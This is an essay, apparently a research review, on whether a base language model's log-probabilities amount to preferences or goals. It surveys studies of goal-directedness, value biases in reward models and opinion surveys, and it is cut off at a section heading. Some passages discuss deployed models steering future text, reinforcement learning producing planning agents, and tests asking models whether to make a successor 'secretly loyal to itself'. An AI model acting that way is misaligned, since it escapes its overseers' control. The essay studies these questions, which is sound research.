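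The main reply is that pretraining never rewards such behaviour. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes pretraining as "consequence-blind" because the training data don't depend on what the model does. The next prefix contains the token that the author wrote, whatever distribution the model reports. In Markov decision process terms, the action has no effect on the next state, so the model can't gain later by misreporting now. Exaggerating the probability of A to 0.98 to get more letters like A would lower its expected score by 1.59 per letter without changing the letters.

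A base model may still take the future into account. Predicting a chess player's next move is easier for a model that considers where the game is heading. Training also rewards accuracy across the whole text, and the network can use its internal calculations at one token when it predicts later ones. Levine and co-authors (2024) tested whether transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, use this to prepare for later tokens. They compared ordinary training with a version that prevented errors at later tokens from altering the calculations at earlier ones. On artificial data designed for the purpose, they found clear evidence that ordinary training teaches a network to calculate things that help only with later tokens. This preparation improves its predictions of later words, but it can't change those words during training. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* emphasises this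 distinction between thinking about the future and trying to influence it.

The reply is weaker once the model is in use, because its output then affects what comes next. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the training data contain no cases in which the model's own predictions changed the outcome. Training therefore gives the model no reason either to take such effects into account or to ignore them, so what it does depends on how it generalises. *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs* predicts that pretraining will produce a consequence-blind model but lists ways in which it might not. The network might develop a goal of its own, or it might just imitate people in the data who try to influence events. Only the first would count against the simulator view, because in the second case the goal belongs to a character.

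A model that steered only when in use would have to distinguish use from training, or it would lose accuracy in training. It would also have to pursue good scores even when its predictions aren't scored. Both are possible, but pretraining directly rewards neither, so steering is a weaker objection to the simulator view of base models than it first appears.

The claim that training data don't depend on the model also becomes less accurate over several generations of models. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives the hypothetical example of a model that finds an especially clear way to explain a formula. Users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, which end up in the next model's training data. If the next model contains the calculation that produced the explanation, training strengthens it. Over time, this could favour calculations that make the world's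 text more like their own output, even though every model is trained only to predict and none has to intend this result. The effect on the recovered reward is the same as when people repost a text.

Post-training by reinforcement learning removes the protection altogether. The model generates its own text and receives a reward for the result, so its actions change what happens next, and training favours actions that lead to higher rewards. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that the resulting model still only predicts, but now predicts only the kind of text that earns a high reward. Training might instead keep the planning machinery that the model used to predict a helpful person and discard the rest of the predictive machinery, leaving an agent that does its own planning.

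## The view that the reward belongs to no agent

On the simulator view, the preferences in a text still belong to a character or a writer. A more sceptical view is that the recovered reward needn't belong to anyone. The recovered return of a text is its log-probability plus a constant, and a base model learns its probabilities from how often people and machines produce each string. On this view, calling the result a reward would be misleading because it reflects only frequency.

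Common words show how far frequency and preference can differ. If "the" makes up one word in twenty and "peace" one in ten thousand, a model based only on these rates would give "the" a reward 6.2 higher, although few writers care more about articles than about peace. Context improves the predictions but doesn't remove the problem. After "in front", the word "of" is almost certain because of grammar, so if we set every state's value to zero, its reward is nearly the highest possible. Habitual errors can also have high rewards. If someone types "definately" nine times in ten, the misspelling has a reward 2.2 higher than the correct spelling, even if that person would welcome a correction.

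Some text has no human author. A server adds a line to its log whenever something happens, and a program fills in a tide table from a formula. If a disk starts to fail and error messages rise from 1% to 50% of a log's lines, the recovered return of an error message rises by 3.9. The engineer in charge wants fewer such messages, and the server doesn't want anything. The engineer chose to keep the log, but wanted it to record whatever happened, so how often each line appears depends on the disk.

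Even when people do choose the words, their choices reflect what they think is worth mentioning as well as what they favour. Holtzman, West and colleagues note in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that language models "only model what people are likely to write". People rarely write down what everyone knows, so an obvious truth may have a lower return than a surprising falsehood.

### One meaning in several wordings

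A return is also assigned to a particular string of words, whereas people usually care about what the words mean. Suppose a survey asks residents what the council should repair first, and 60% of the replies name the bridge, split equally among "the bridge", "the old bridge" and "the river crossing". The other 40% all read "the school". Each wording for the bridge has a log-probability of −1.61, and "the school" has −0.92, so the recovered return ranks the school first although most residents chose the bridge. If we add the probabilities of the three wordings before taking the logarithm, the bridge gets −0.51 and comes first.

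Holtzman and colleagues call this surface-form competition. In one example, they ask GPT-3 to name the most populous nation in North America. Given the options "USA" and "Canada", it assigns the higher probability to "USA". When "U.S. of A." replaces "USA", it assigns the higher probability to "Canada", because people rarely write "U.S. of A."

Their remedy is to divide each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, such as "the answer is:". An answer then scores well if the question makes it much more likely than the neutral prompt does. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy from 61.0% to 66.7% on a test of common sense and from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on another set of science questions. In terms of the recovered reward, the remedy replaces the uniform default with a reference distribution.

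*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings can't change a model's answer if the strings outside the list of options have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. If a questionnaire offered only "the bridge" and "the school", the gap would be 0.2 and the other two wordings would have a total probability of 0.4, so competition could reverse the result, as it does here.

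The survey replies alone don't show which ranking is right. If residents first decided what to repair and then how to phrase it, they preferred the bridge by 0.41, the logarithm of 60/40. If they chose directly among four phrases, as a soft agent would, they preferred the school by 0.69, and the bridge came up more often only because there are more ways to mention it. The first account is much more believable for people. But it requires deciding which strings mean the same thing, which the inverse soft Bellman calculation doesn't do.

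### When a goal helps to predict behaviour

For every base model, there is some reward that fits, so the existence of one doesn't show that it belongs to any agent. A useful test has to be one that a system can fail. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposes a test based on prediction, in which we attribute beliefs and desires to a system and predict that it will do what would be rational given them. Any system whose behaviour we can predict and explain in this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

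The stance also has to make prediction easier. An earlier passage by Dennett, reproduced in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), describes computers whose behaviour we can predict "most efficiently" by adopting the stance. Predicting the next token from the recovered reward saves no work, because we had to calculate each token's reward from its probability. The stance works much better on a writer. If a letter begins with a complaint about lorries, we can guess, without calculating any probabilities, that its author will oppose a new road.

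Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, looks for unity in behaviour. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different signals. These actions share the goal of getting food, which a purely physiological account wouldn't reveal. For a base model, the strings with high returns include server messages, greetings and common misspellings. The only thing they all share is that they are common, which we can explain without a goal.

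Dennett's definition makes agency depend partly on what an observer finds useful. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, prefers to treat a useful explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, much as the success of gravitational explanations is evidence of gravity. To the objection that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only produce statistically likely text, he replies that training a system to reduce prediction errors could still give it internal states that work as beliefs, because accurate beliefs help with prediction. His reply is more convincing for beliefs than for desires, because accurate beliefs about the world help a predictor whatever people write about, while a preference for certain content would make its predictions worse.

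### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compare two ways of describing a system. A device description lists what the system does in each situation, and an agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system mostly acts to achieve it. Each description has a starting weight, and in the most general version a description that takes ℓ bits to write down has weight 2^(−ℓ). Let M_d be the probability that the device descriptions, averaged with these weights, give to the observed behaviour, and let M_g be the same for the agent descriptions. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then

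P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

A falling stone counts as a device under this test, because Newton's laws predict its path more simply than a wish to reach the ground, which wouldn't explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally short. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo looks like an agent, because "it wants to win" is short, while a mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of numbers.

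A base model's network is also a huge list of numbers, but the recovered reward is no shorter. If the model's next-token probabilities take N bits to describe, so do their logarithms, and both descriptions predict the text equally well. The probability that the model is an agent then stays close to one half, where it started. Orseau and colleagues note that when any device can be rewritten as an agent without a longer description, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest doubling the length penalty on goals for one version of their method. Under that rule, the recovered reward would be less probable than the plain list of probabilities by a factor of 2^N.

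A much shorter goal, to give a high probability to whatever people write next, might do better. But this is the predictor's goal, and it includes no preference about what the text says. It is also short only for an observer who already knows how people write. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence, since they define agency relative to what the observer knows and can compute.

### Measuring goal-directedness

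MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the same soft agents as the implicit Q-function. They start with a candidate utility function and work out how a soft-optimal agent with that utility would behave at each level of rationality β, which is one divided by the temperature. They then find the β that best predicts the system's actual behaviour and compare it with guessing at random among k possible actions:

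MEG = max over β of the expected sum of [log π_β(a|s) − log(1/k)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. In one example, a mouse can go left or right, and there is cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. Multiplying the utility by a positive constant doesn't affect the score, because β adjusts to compensate.

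If we let the utility be any function of the text, the soft agent that best fits a base model is the base model itself. Its goal-directedness score per token is the logarithm of the vocabulary size minus the average entropy of its predictions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an average entropy of 3 nats, the score is 7.8. A program that prints the same log message forever has zero entropy and scores 10.8, so it would count as more goal-directed than the base model. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem and say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. They instead define utility over things outside the system's actions, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese.

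A system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't influence, so its MEG for that goal is zero. During pretraining, the text is fixed in advance, so a base model has zero MEG for every goal about what people write or what happens in the world. Its MEG for such goals can be positive only once people use its output.

The two letter-writers who disagree about a planned road show what might happen then. Suppose a letter for the road (A) raises the chance of building it, a letter against it (B) lowers the chance by the same amount, and a request for a smaller road (C) makes no difference. If we treat each letter as one action and building the road as the goal, author 1 scores 0.72 out of a possible 1.10. So does author 2, because β can be negative and MEG counts working against a goal as goal-directed too. An equal mixture of the two authors scores zero because its letters raise and lower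 the chance equally. After the greeting that author 1 uses more often, author 1 has a weight of 0.9 and the mixture scores 0.42.

The zero depends on which goal we test. If letters A and B both provoke a public quarrel and letter C doesn't, the mixture scores 0.15 for the goal of causing a quarrel, though perhaps neither author wanted one. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such dependence is unavoidable. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger, and its score can depend on which of these goals we test. They conclude that such measures show how well a formal model fits a system, but can't establish objectively that the system has a goal. That seems right for a single score, but comparisons between specific goals can still be informative, as when Author 1 scores much higher for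 the road than for the quarrel.

### Tests on recent language models

Most recent experiments give a language model a goal and measure how well the model pursues it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) estimates from simpler tasks how far a model's abilities would let it improve on random behaviour, and defines goal-directedness as the share of that improvement the model achieves. In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of each block's height. Most models available in spring 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took fewer measurements than when measuring was the whole task.

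Under this definition, the mixture of letters scores 0.70 when the recovered return is the goal. It writes letter C one time in ten, although A and B have higher returns. So the model isn't fully goal-directed even toward a reward calculated from its own probabilities, unless we also assume that it values variety.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square in small mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance, which suggests that it was responding to the task and not to incidental features. But when a maze contained a key and no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Keys are usually useful in games and stories, so this may be a habit learned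 from text and not a second goal. We can't tell which from the moves alone, so Arghal and colleagues also examined the network's internal activity and found a rough map of the maze that was broadly consistent with the model's moves.

Inferring beliefs from behaviour also requires restrictions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They inferred a single number from some of a model's answers, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and tried to predict the model's other answers from it. They point out that one number could encode any behaviour if its link to the answers were unrestricted, so they required the chance of an action, such as ordering the test, to rise steadily with the belief. Under this restriction, the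 number accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the most capable models' answers but predicted weaker models' answers much less well.

For desires, *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that as models get larger, the value they assign to a gamble comes closer to the average value of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. These utilities concern events that the text describes, so the competition between wordings does not affect them. But all of these experiments rely on models that can answer questions or follow instructions, which base models are not trained to do. The experiments show how a language model could pass a test of agency, but not whether a base model would.

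### Separating a goal from a way of choosing

All these tests assume something about how an agent gets from its goal to its actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that without such an assumption, behaviour doesn't determine the reward. The paper describes a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same behaviour.

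One might hope to rule out such planners by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and reward together. Three explanations are then about as simple as any can be:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner just produces the observed behaviour.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
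- The person gets the negative of that reward and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The proof is that any explanation that fits has to generate the behaviour, and a few extra lines of code turn the behaviour into any of these three explanations. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. A simplicity rule therefore can't distinguish a person who pursues a goal competently from one who wants the opposite and always chooses badly.

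Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that an explanation most people would find reasonable is much longer, because it has to specify each bias in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

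The simplest recovered reward for a base model, log π(a|s) with every state's value set to zero, is a soft version of the second explanation. It rewards each token according to how often the model writes it, and the agent considers only the next token. The ambiguity also goes beyond the freedom to shape rewards, because reversing the signs of the reward and the temperature reverses the ranking of finished texts. We rule this out only by assuming that the temperature is positive, so that writers tend to write what they prefer.

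### What we assume about people

Economists infer people's preferences from their choices, and everyone else does so informally. One could object that if this is legitimate for people, it should be legitimate for a base model too. The objection does show that we can't dismiss the recovered reward just because it comes from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to people, and they acknowledge that economists' "revealed preferences" are often an acceptable approximation, although someone who fails to reach a goal didn't necessarily want to fail.

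They explain our success with people by normative assumptions, which are shared beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. For example, we assume that someone who types "definately" meant to spell the word correctly. These assumptions can't come from behaviour alone. We can extend them to the people who wrote a corpus, at least when we know who was writing and what else they could have written. Extending them to a server log makes no sense, and extending them to a base model assumes the disputed point, that the model is enough like a person. The objection therefore helps to defend attributing the reward to human authors much more than attributing it to the model.

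### When a group counts as an agent

A corpus has many authors, but that doesn't rule out a single agent, because companies and committees can have goals that differ from those of their members. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit defended this idea in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) gives their definition of an agent as a system that represents how things are, has motives for how they should be, and acts on its environment when the two don't match. The definition doesn't require a single body or mind, and List and Pettit give a simple robot as an example.

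A town council could meet these conditions, since it can read a traffic report, compare it with its plans, vote for a road and reconsider when the money runs out. The people whose writing makes up a corpus have no such procedure. The corpus can contain letters for and against the road, and nobody has to reconcile them. *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) adds that corporations remain the same agent over time through stable institutional practices, such as the law, and an internet crawl lacks these practices too.

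Some parts of a corpus are closer to the work of a single agent. The editors of an encyclopedia correct each other, enforce common rules and remove contradictions, so a reward recovered from its articles might partly describe a goal of the group. This would support the idea of a composite author for that part of the corpus, but because the editors work as an organised group rather than because their text is averaged.

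### Preferences defined as log-probabilities

Active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, seems to remove the gap between frequency and preference. It represents an organism's preferences as a probability distribution p over what it might observe, and defines the value of an observation as log p. A healthy person, for example, gives a high probability to a body temperature near 37°C. Lee and colleagues define utilities in a similar way. If we accept this kind of definition, the log-probability of a text is a preference without further argument.

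But the theory needs a second distribution to explain action. Let q be the organism's prediction of what it will observe if it acts in a certain way. Apart from seeking information, it chooses actions that make the following sum small:

Σ q(o) log (q(o)/p(o))

The sum is zero when the predicted observations match the preferred ones. Someone with a fever may predict a temperature of 39°C tomorrow and still prefer 37°C, and the difference is a reason to take medicine. Only log p measures what the person wants here, since log q measures what they expect.

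Pretraining gives a base model one distribution, which it learns as a prediction. If we also treat that distribution as the preference p, a model that samples from it always produces the preferred mixture of texts. The same is true of a program that prints letters at the rates at which they occur in English. For p to be a preference in any stronger sense, the system should act to restore it after a disturbance, as a feverish body sweats to cool down. But if someone inserts a line of gibberish into a prompt, a base model usually raises the probability of further gibberish, because gibberish in the training data often continues for several lines.

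## Whether base models favour the same things across prompts

A base model asked what matters most might sometimes answer "freedom" and sometimes "love", and the views differ on how changing the prompt should affect its answers. If the model is a composite author with values, it should rank the two answers much the same way after any prompt. If each writer or character has a separate reward, the ranking should change when the prompt suggests a different speaker. A pure predictor has no preferences beyond the make-up of its data, so it should give each answer about as often as people do after similar text. If the recovered reward reflects only frequency, common words should score well even when they are poor answers.

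These predictions overlap. Suppose 70% of the people who answer the question in a corpus say "freedom" 60% of the time and "love" 10% of the time, and the other 30% do the reverse. A base model that has learned the corpus gives "freedom" a probability of 0.45 and "love" 0.25 for every rewording that both groups are equally likely to use. Steady answers across rewordings therefore fit a composite author, a set of personas and a predictor equally well.

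The views differ more clearly when the prompt contains evidence about the speaker. If the preceding sentence is 20 times as likely to come from the smaller group, the probabilities become 0.15 for "freedom" and 0.55 for "love". The composite view would fit any result if context could change its author's preferences freely, so it can be tested only if we require those preferences to be fairly steady.

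### Freedom and love

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They began with ten leading reward models, six based on Meta's Llama models and four on Google's Gemma models. Developers use reward models in post-training to score a language model's responses. They usually make a reward model by training an existing language model on pairs of responses, so that it gives a higher score to the response people preferred.

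Half of the 54 prompts were versions of "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked for the worst thing. The reward models scored one-word answers from a dictionary that psychologists developed to measure two broad kinds of concern. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", relate to individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", relate to other people.

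When prompted for the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. But both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

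When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. Greater familiarity with agency words would not explain this, since it would raise their rank in both cases. In a second dictionary, of moral words, words about care reversed as expected. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the two families differed in the same direction whether the prompt asked for the best or the worst, as they would if familiarity were the cause. Those differences are hard to interpret as values, since few people would name the same thing as both best and worst.

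To find out where the difference between agency and communion came from, Christian and colleagues examined the next-token probabilities of two base models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They ranked 82 nouns in both models' vocabularies. Shaping freedom doesn't affect this comparison, because the probabilities determine the differences in Q between tokens that follow the same prompt.

The base models showed the same pattern as the reward models. A three-way interaction measures whether the gap between agency and communion words depends on both the model and whether the prompt asks for the best or the worst. This interaction was significant in the base models (F(1,208) = 43.2, p < 0.001), so the pattern existed before post-training. In the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, which have had post-training, the F value was 58.3.

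The figure of 208 comes from the number of prompts. The 54 prompts, two models and two kinds of word give 216 median ranks, and subtracting the eight group averages estimated from them leaves 208. The result is thus strong evidence that the difference persists when the prompts are reworded. It is much weaker evidence about base models in general, because it involves only one model from each family and all the prompts ask one of two questions. None of the prompts suggests who is speaking, so the author weights should hardly change between them. We would expect the same result if Llama's training data contained more text by people who praise freedom, and Gemma's more by people who praise love.

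### A reward that compares two models

Christian and colleagues also calculated a reward from the difference between two models. In post-training with a reward r, a common aim is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model, π₁. The best resulting model, π₂, gives response y to prompt x a probability proportional to π₁(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/α), where α sets how costly it is to move away. Solving for the reward gives

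r(x,y) = α log (π₂(y|x)/π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

where c(x) is a number that depends only on the prompt. The formula works for almost any two models, even if nobody made one from the other. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Compared with the recovered reward for a single model, it replaces the uniform default with Gemma's own habits.

This reward can be large even for tokens that neither model is likely to write. A stray symbol, for instance, gets a large reward if one model gives it a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. An invented example, with α set to 1 and c(x) to 0, shows the effect.

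| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.41 | −0.20 |
| Freedom | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.39 | 0.17 |
| Stray symbol | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.91 | 0.00 |

Both models in the example write "love" more often than "freedom", yet "freedom" has the higher reward, because the reward measures model 2 only relative to model 1. Preferences that the models share cancel out, so the reward can't show what either model favours overall. The log-ratio is a reward that would turn model 1 into model 2. The weighted score shows which differences would be noticeable in the models' output, but it isn't a reward that would turn one model into the other.

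To check the weighted score, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the fine-tuned model with the original, using the same prompt format as in the fine-tuning, those ten words had the ten highest scores.

They then compared the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, asking each for the greatest thing ever. Among the more than 85,000 tokens the models share, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes. But "That" came second in the first comparison, presumably because it often begins a full sentence, so the score also reflects habits of phrasing.

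### How much preference training removes

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from these two instruction-tuned models, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the models narrowed early in training, levelled off about a third of the way through and never closed. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based model's rose for communion words such as "families".

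More data reduced the gap in experiments with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more to overcome it. But a reward model based on Qwen2.5 3B, which favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, still differed from both of the others after about 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another group still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group used a training method designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, and this may have preserved the difference too.

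The gap persists after so much training, but this doesn't favour either a value or a statistical habit as the explanation. Preference data typically compare full responses to ordinary requests, so training on them may do little to change how a network ranks one-word answers about the greatest thing ever. Pretraining also involves far more text than preference training, so we would expect author weights learned from it to change slowly.

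### The coin flip

The greatest-thing prompts have no correct answer to compare a base model's probabilities with, but Marks and colleagues used a prompt that does. In it, a user tells an AI assistant that a coin flip will decide which of two tasks it must do. In one example, heads means calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program to poison a city's water supply as harmfully as possible. The text stops just before the user reports the result.

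Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. If we read these probabilities as the choices of a soft agent at temperature 1, its Q-value for heads is about 4.5 higher than for tails. Marks and colleagues paired each of five tasks that the model likes with each of five that it dislikes, with heads and tails assigned both ways, which made 50 variants. The post-trained model gave substantially higher probabilities to the results that led to its preferred tasks, while its base model typically gave each result about 50%.

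A fair coin lands heads half the time whoever flips it, so a mixture of authors should predict about 50% whatever the author weights are. Fiction is an exception, because a novelist can choose how the coin lands. The persona view implies the same prediction, since the user doesn't control the coin and the assistant isn't speaking. A composite author with a steady dislike of mass poisoning would have written "heads", because a composite author is a single agent that chooses every word, including the result of the flip. The base model's result therefore counts against a composite author with strong values about harm. But the result covers only one model and one kind of choice, and a composite author might care more about realism than about the victims of the poisoning.

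The post-trained result is harder to explain as prediction. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have acquired preferences like the assistant's, that it may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the assistant would prefer, or that the assistant's traits may have spread to other characters, including the user. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) points out that standard post-training scores only the assistant's words, so it gives the model no direct information about what users write. The paper repeated the task with other instruction-tuned models, and in all six comparisons the assistant's preferences between tasks helped to predict which coin flips the model would bias most.

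A similar bias appears when a post-trained model makes the choice itself. In *Value Leakage* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had to choose activities at random. Without tools, the correlation between its choices and its stated preferences was 0.82. When it could use a program that flipped a fair coin, the correlation fell to 0.14. But even post-trained models' preferences depend on context, so a steady preference in one test doesn't guarantee the same preference in another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that five models' rankings of 15 countries on traits changed substantially across five deployment contexts.

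### Opinion surveys

Surveys cover many more subjects than one-word answers and coin flips, and they let us compare models with real people. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They compared each model's probabilities for the options with the answers of 60 groups of Americans, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match.

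All the base models most resembled people who were moderate, had lower incomes and were Protestant or Roman Catholic. The differences were small. OpenAI's ada, for example, scored 0.833 for people earning under $30,000 and 0.807 for those earning $100,000 or more. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the models were alike because their training data came from similar groups of internet writers, which would mean that the models had similar author weights.

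They also tested whether a model resembled the same people on every topic. For the base models, the group that matched best overall was also the best match on only 56% to 62% of topics. This looks more like a mixture of authors than one author with consistent views, although individual people can be inconsistent too. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group usually made them somewhat more like that group. The improvement was similar for most groups, so the models still matched some better than others. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that prompting was also not enough to correct reward models' poor match with several groups.

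In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) raise a serious objection to comparing models' survey answers with those of human groups. They gave 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and found that all the models were biased towards the option labelled "A". When they averaged over every order of the options, the base models' answers were close to uniform, regardless of size or training data. A model that answers almost at random will seem to resemble whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. They found that this also explained the apparent match with particular groups in other surveys.

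The bias towards "A" also shows that a consistent preference doesn't necessarily reflect a value. The bias holds across questions about sex, health insurance and employment, but nobody would attribute it to an author's values.

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoid the labels in *Emulate or Estimate?* by letting models answer in their own words. They had three base models continue an interview containing one of 59 questions about economic issues, generated 100 answers to each question, and used another language model to match the answers to the survey's options. The base models came closer to the human answers than their post-trained versions did in every comparison. They also did better than a uniform spread of answers in 20 of 21 comparisons when the measure gave partial credit for nearby options, but in only 11 of 21 when it did not, so they were still far from accurate.

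When the participant in the interview first said something like "I am a Democrat", the base models' answers changed. The groups that differed most in the models' answers tended to be those that differ most in reality, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.75. The base models' differences between groups were about 70% as large as those among people. The post-trained models' differences were about twice as large as people's, which suggests stereotyping. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) likewise found that base models matched human behaviour better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison.

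Author weights can explain why the differences were too small. If the model still puts 15% of the weight on Republicans after a claim to be a Democrat, and 15% on Democrats after a claim to be a Republican, the difference between the two sets of answers shrinks to 70% of its full size. But the difference would shrink by the same amount if the model identified each group perfectly and gave an answer unrelated to the group 30% of the time. The experiment shows that base models' opinions depend on who seems to be speaking, but not that the models update their author weights correctly.

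In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared models' opinions directly with their training text. They classified samples from four pretraining datasets and found 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. They then measured how strongly the documents supported or opposed eight kinds of policy, and compared this with the answers of models trained on those datasets. The correlation was 0.92 between the base version of OLMo 3 and its main pretraining data, 0.88 for Falcon 2, and a statistically insignificant 0.66 for Pythia.

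This is what we would expect if a model's opinions came from its data. However, each correlation is based on only eight policies, and the datasets' positions had an average correlation of 0.96 with each other, so a model would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues also caution that the correlations don't establish a cause, which would require changing the data.

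### Changing the text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter base models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, such as news articles and stories, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for one model and well in those added for the other. The added documents made up about 1% of the training data.

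The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it choices between a good and a bad action, such as whether to make its successor secretly loyal to itself. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Pretraining data | Questions with related documents | Other questions |
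|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A small change in the data thus greatly changed what the model favoured. Tice and colleagues call the tendencies they measured an "alignment prior", which they define as the range of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it acts as a particular persona. This definition fits the persona view well, because it allows that the same model might behave quite differently as another character.

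A mixture of authors also can't fully explain the result. The added documents mostly describe what AI systems do, and they aren't presented as written by an AI assistant. A model that only gave more weight to these documents' authors would become more likely to write similar reports and stories. To choose differently when told it is an assistant, a model has to learn something about AI characters from descriptions and apply it when speaking as one.

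Simple frequency matching can't explain these results either. Suppose that 0.25% of the original data showed AI systems making such choices, and that they chose badly 45% of the time. If the model chose badly as often as the AI systems in its training data, adding 1% of text about well-behaved AI would reduce bad choices to 9%, as Tice and colleagues observed. But adding the same amount of text about badly behaved AI would increase them to 89%, and the observed figure was only 51%. This may be because an AI assistant in a prompt resembles the well-behaved systems in the documents more than the badly behaved ones.

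Tice and colleagues changed the base models' choices more by adding about 500 million tokens of these documents near the end of training than by spreading more than 5 billion tokens of them throughout. A perfect learner would weight text by how often it appears, regardless of when. Real networks are also affected by timing, so author weights describe them only approximately.

The effects partly survived post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, so post-training didn't preserve the order of the base models. The models were relatively small, each version was trained only once, and two-option questions may not predict how a model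 would act in a longer task.

### How to tell values from author weights

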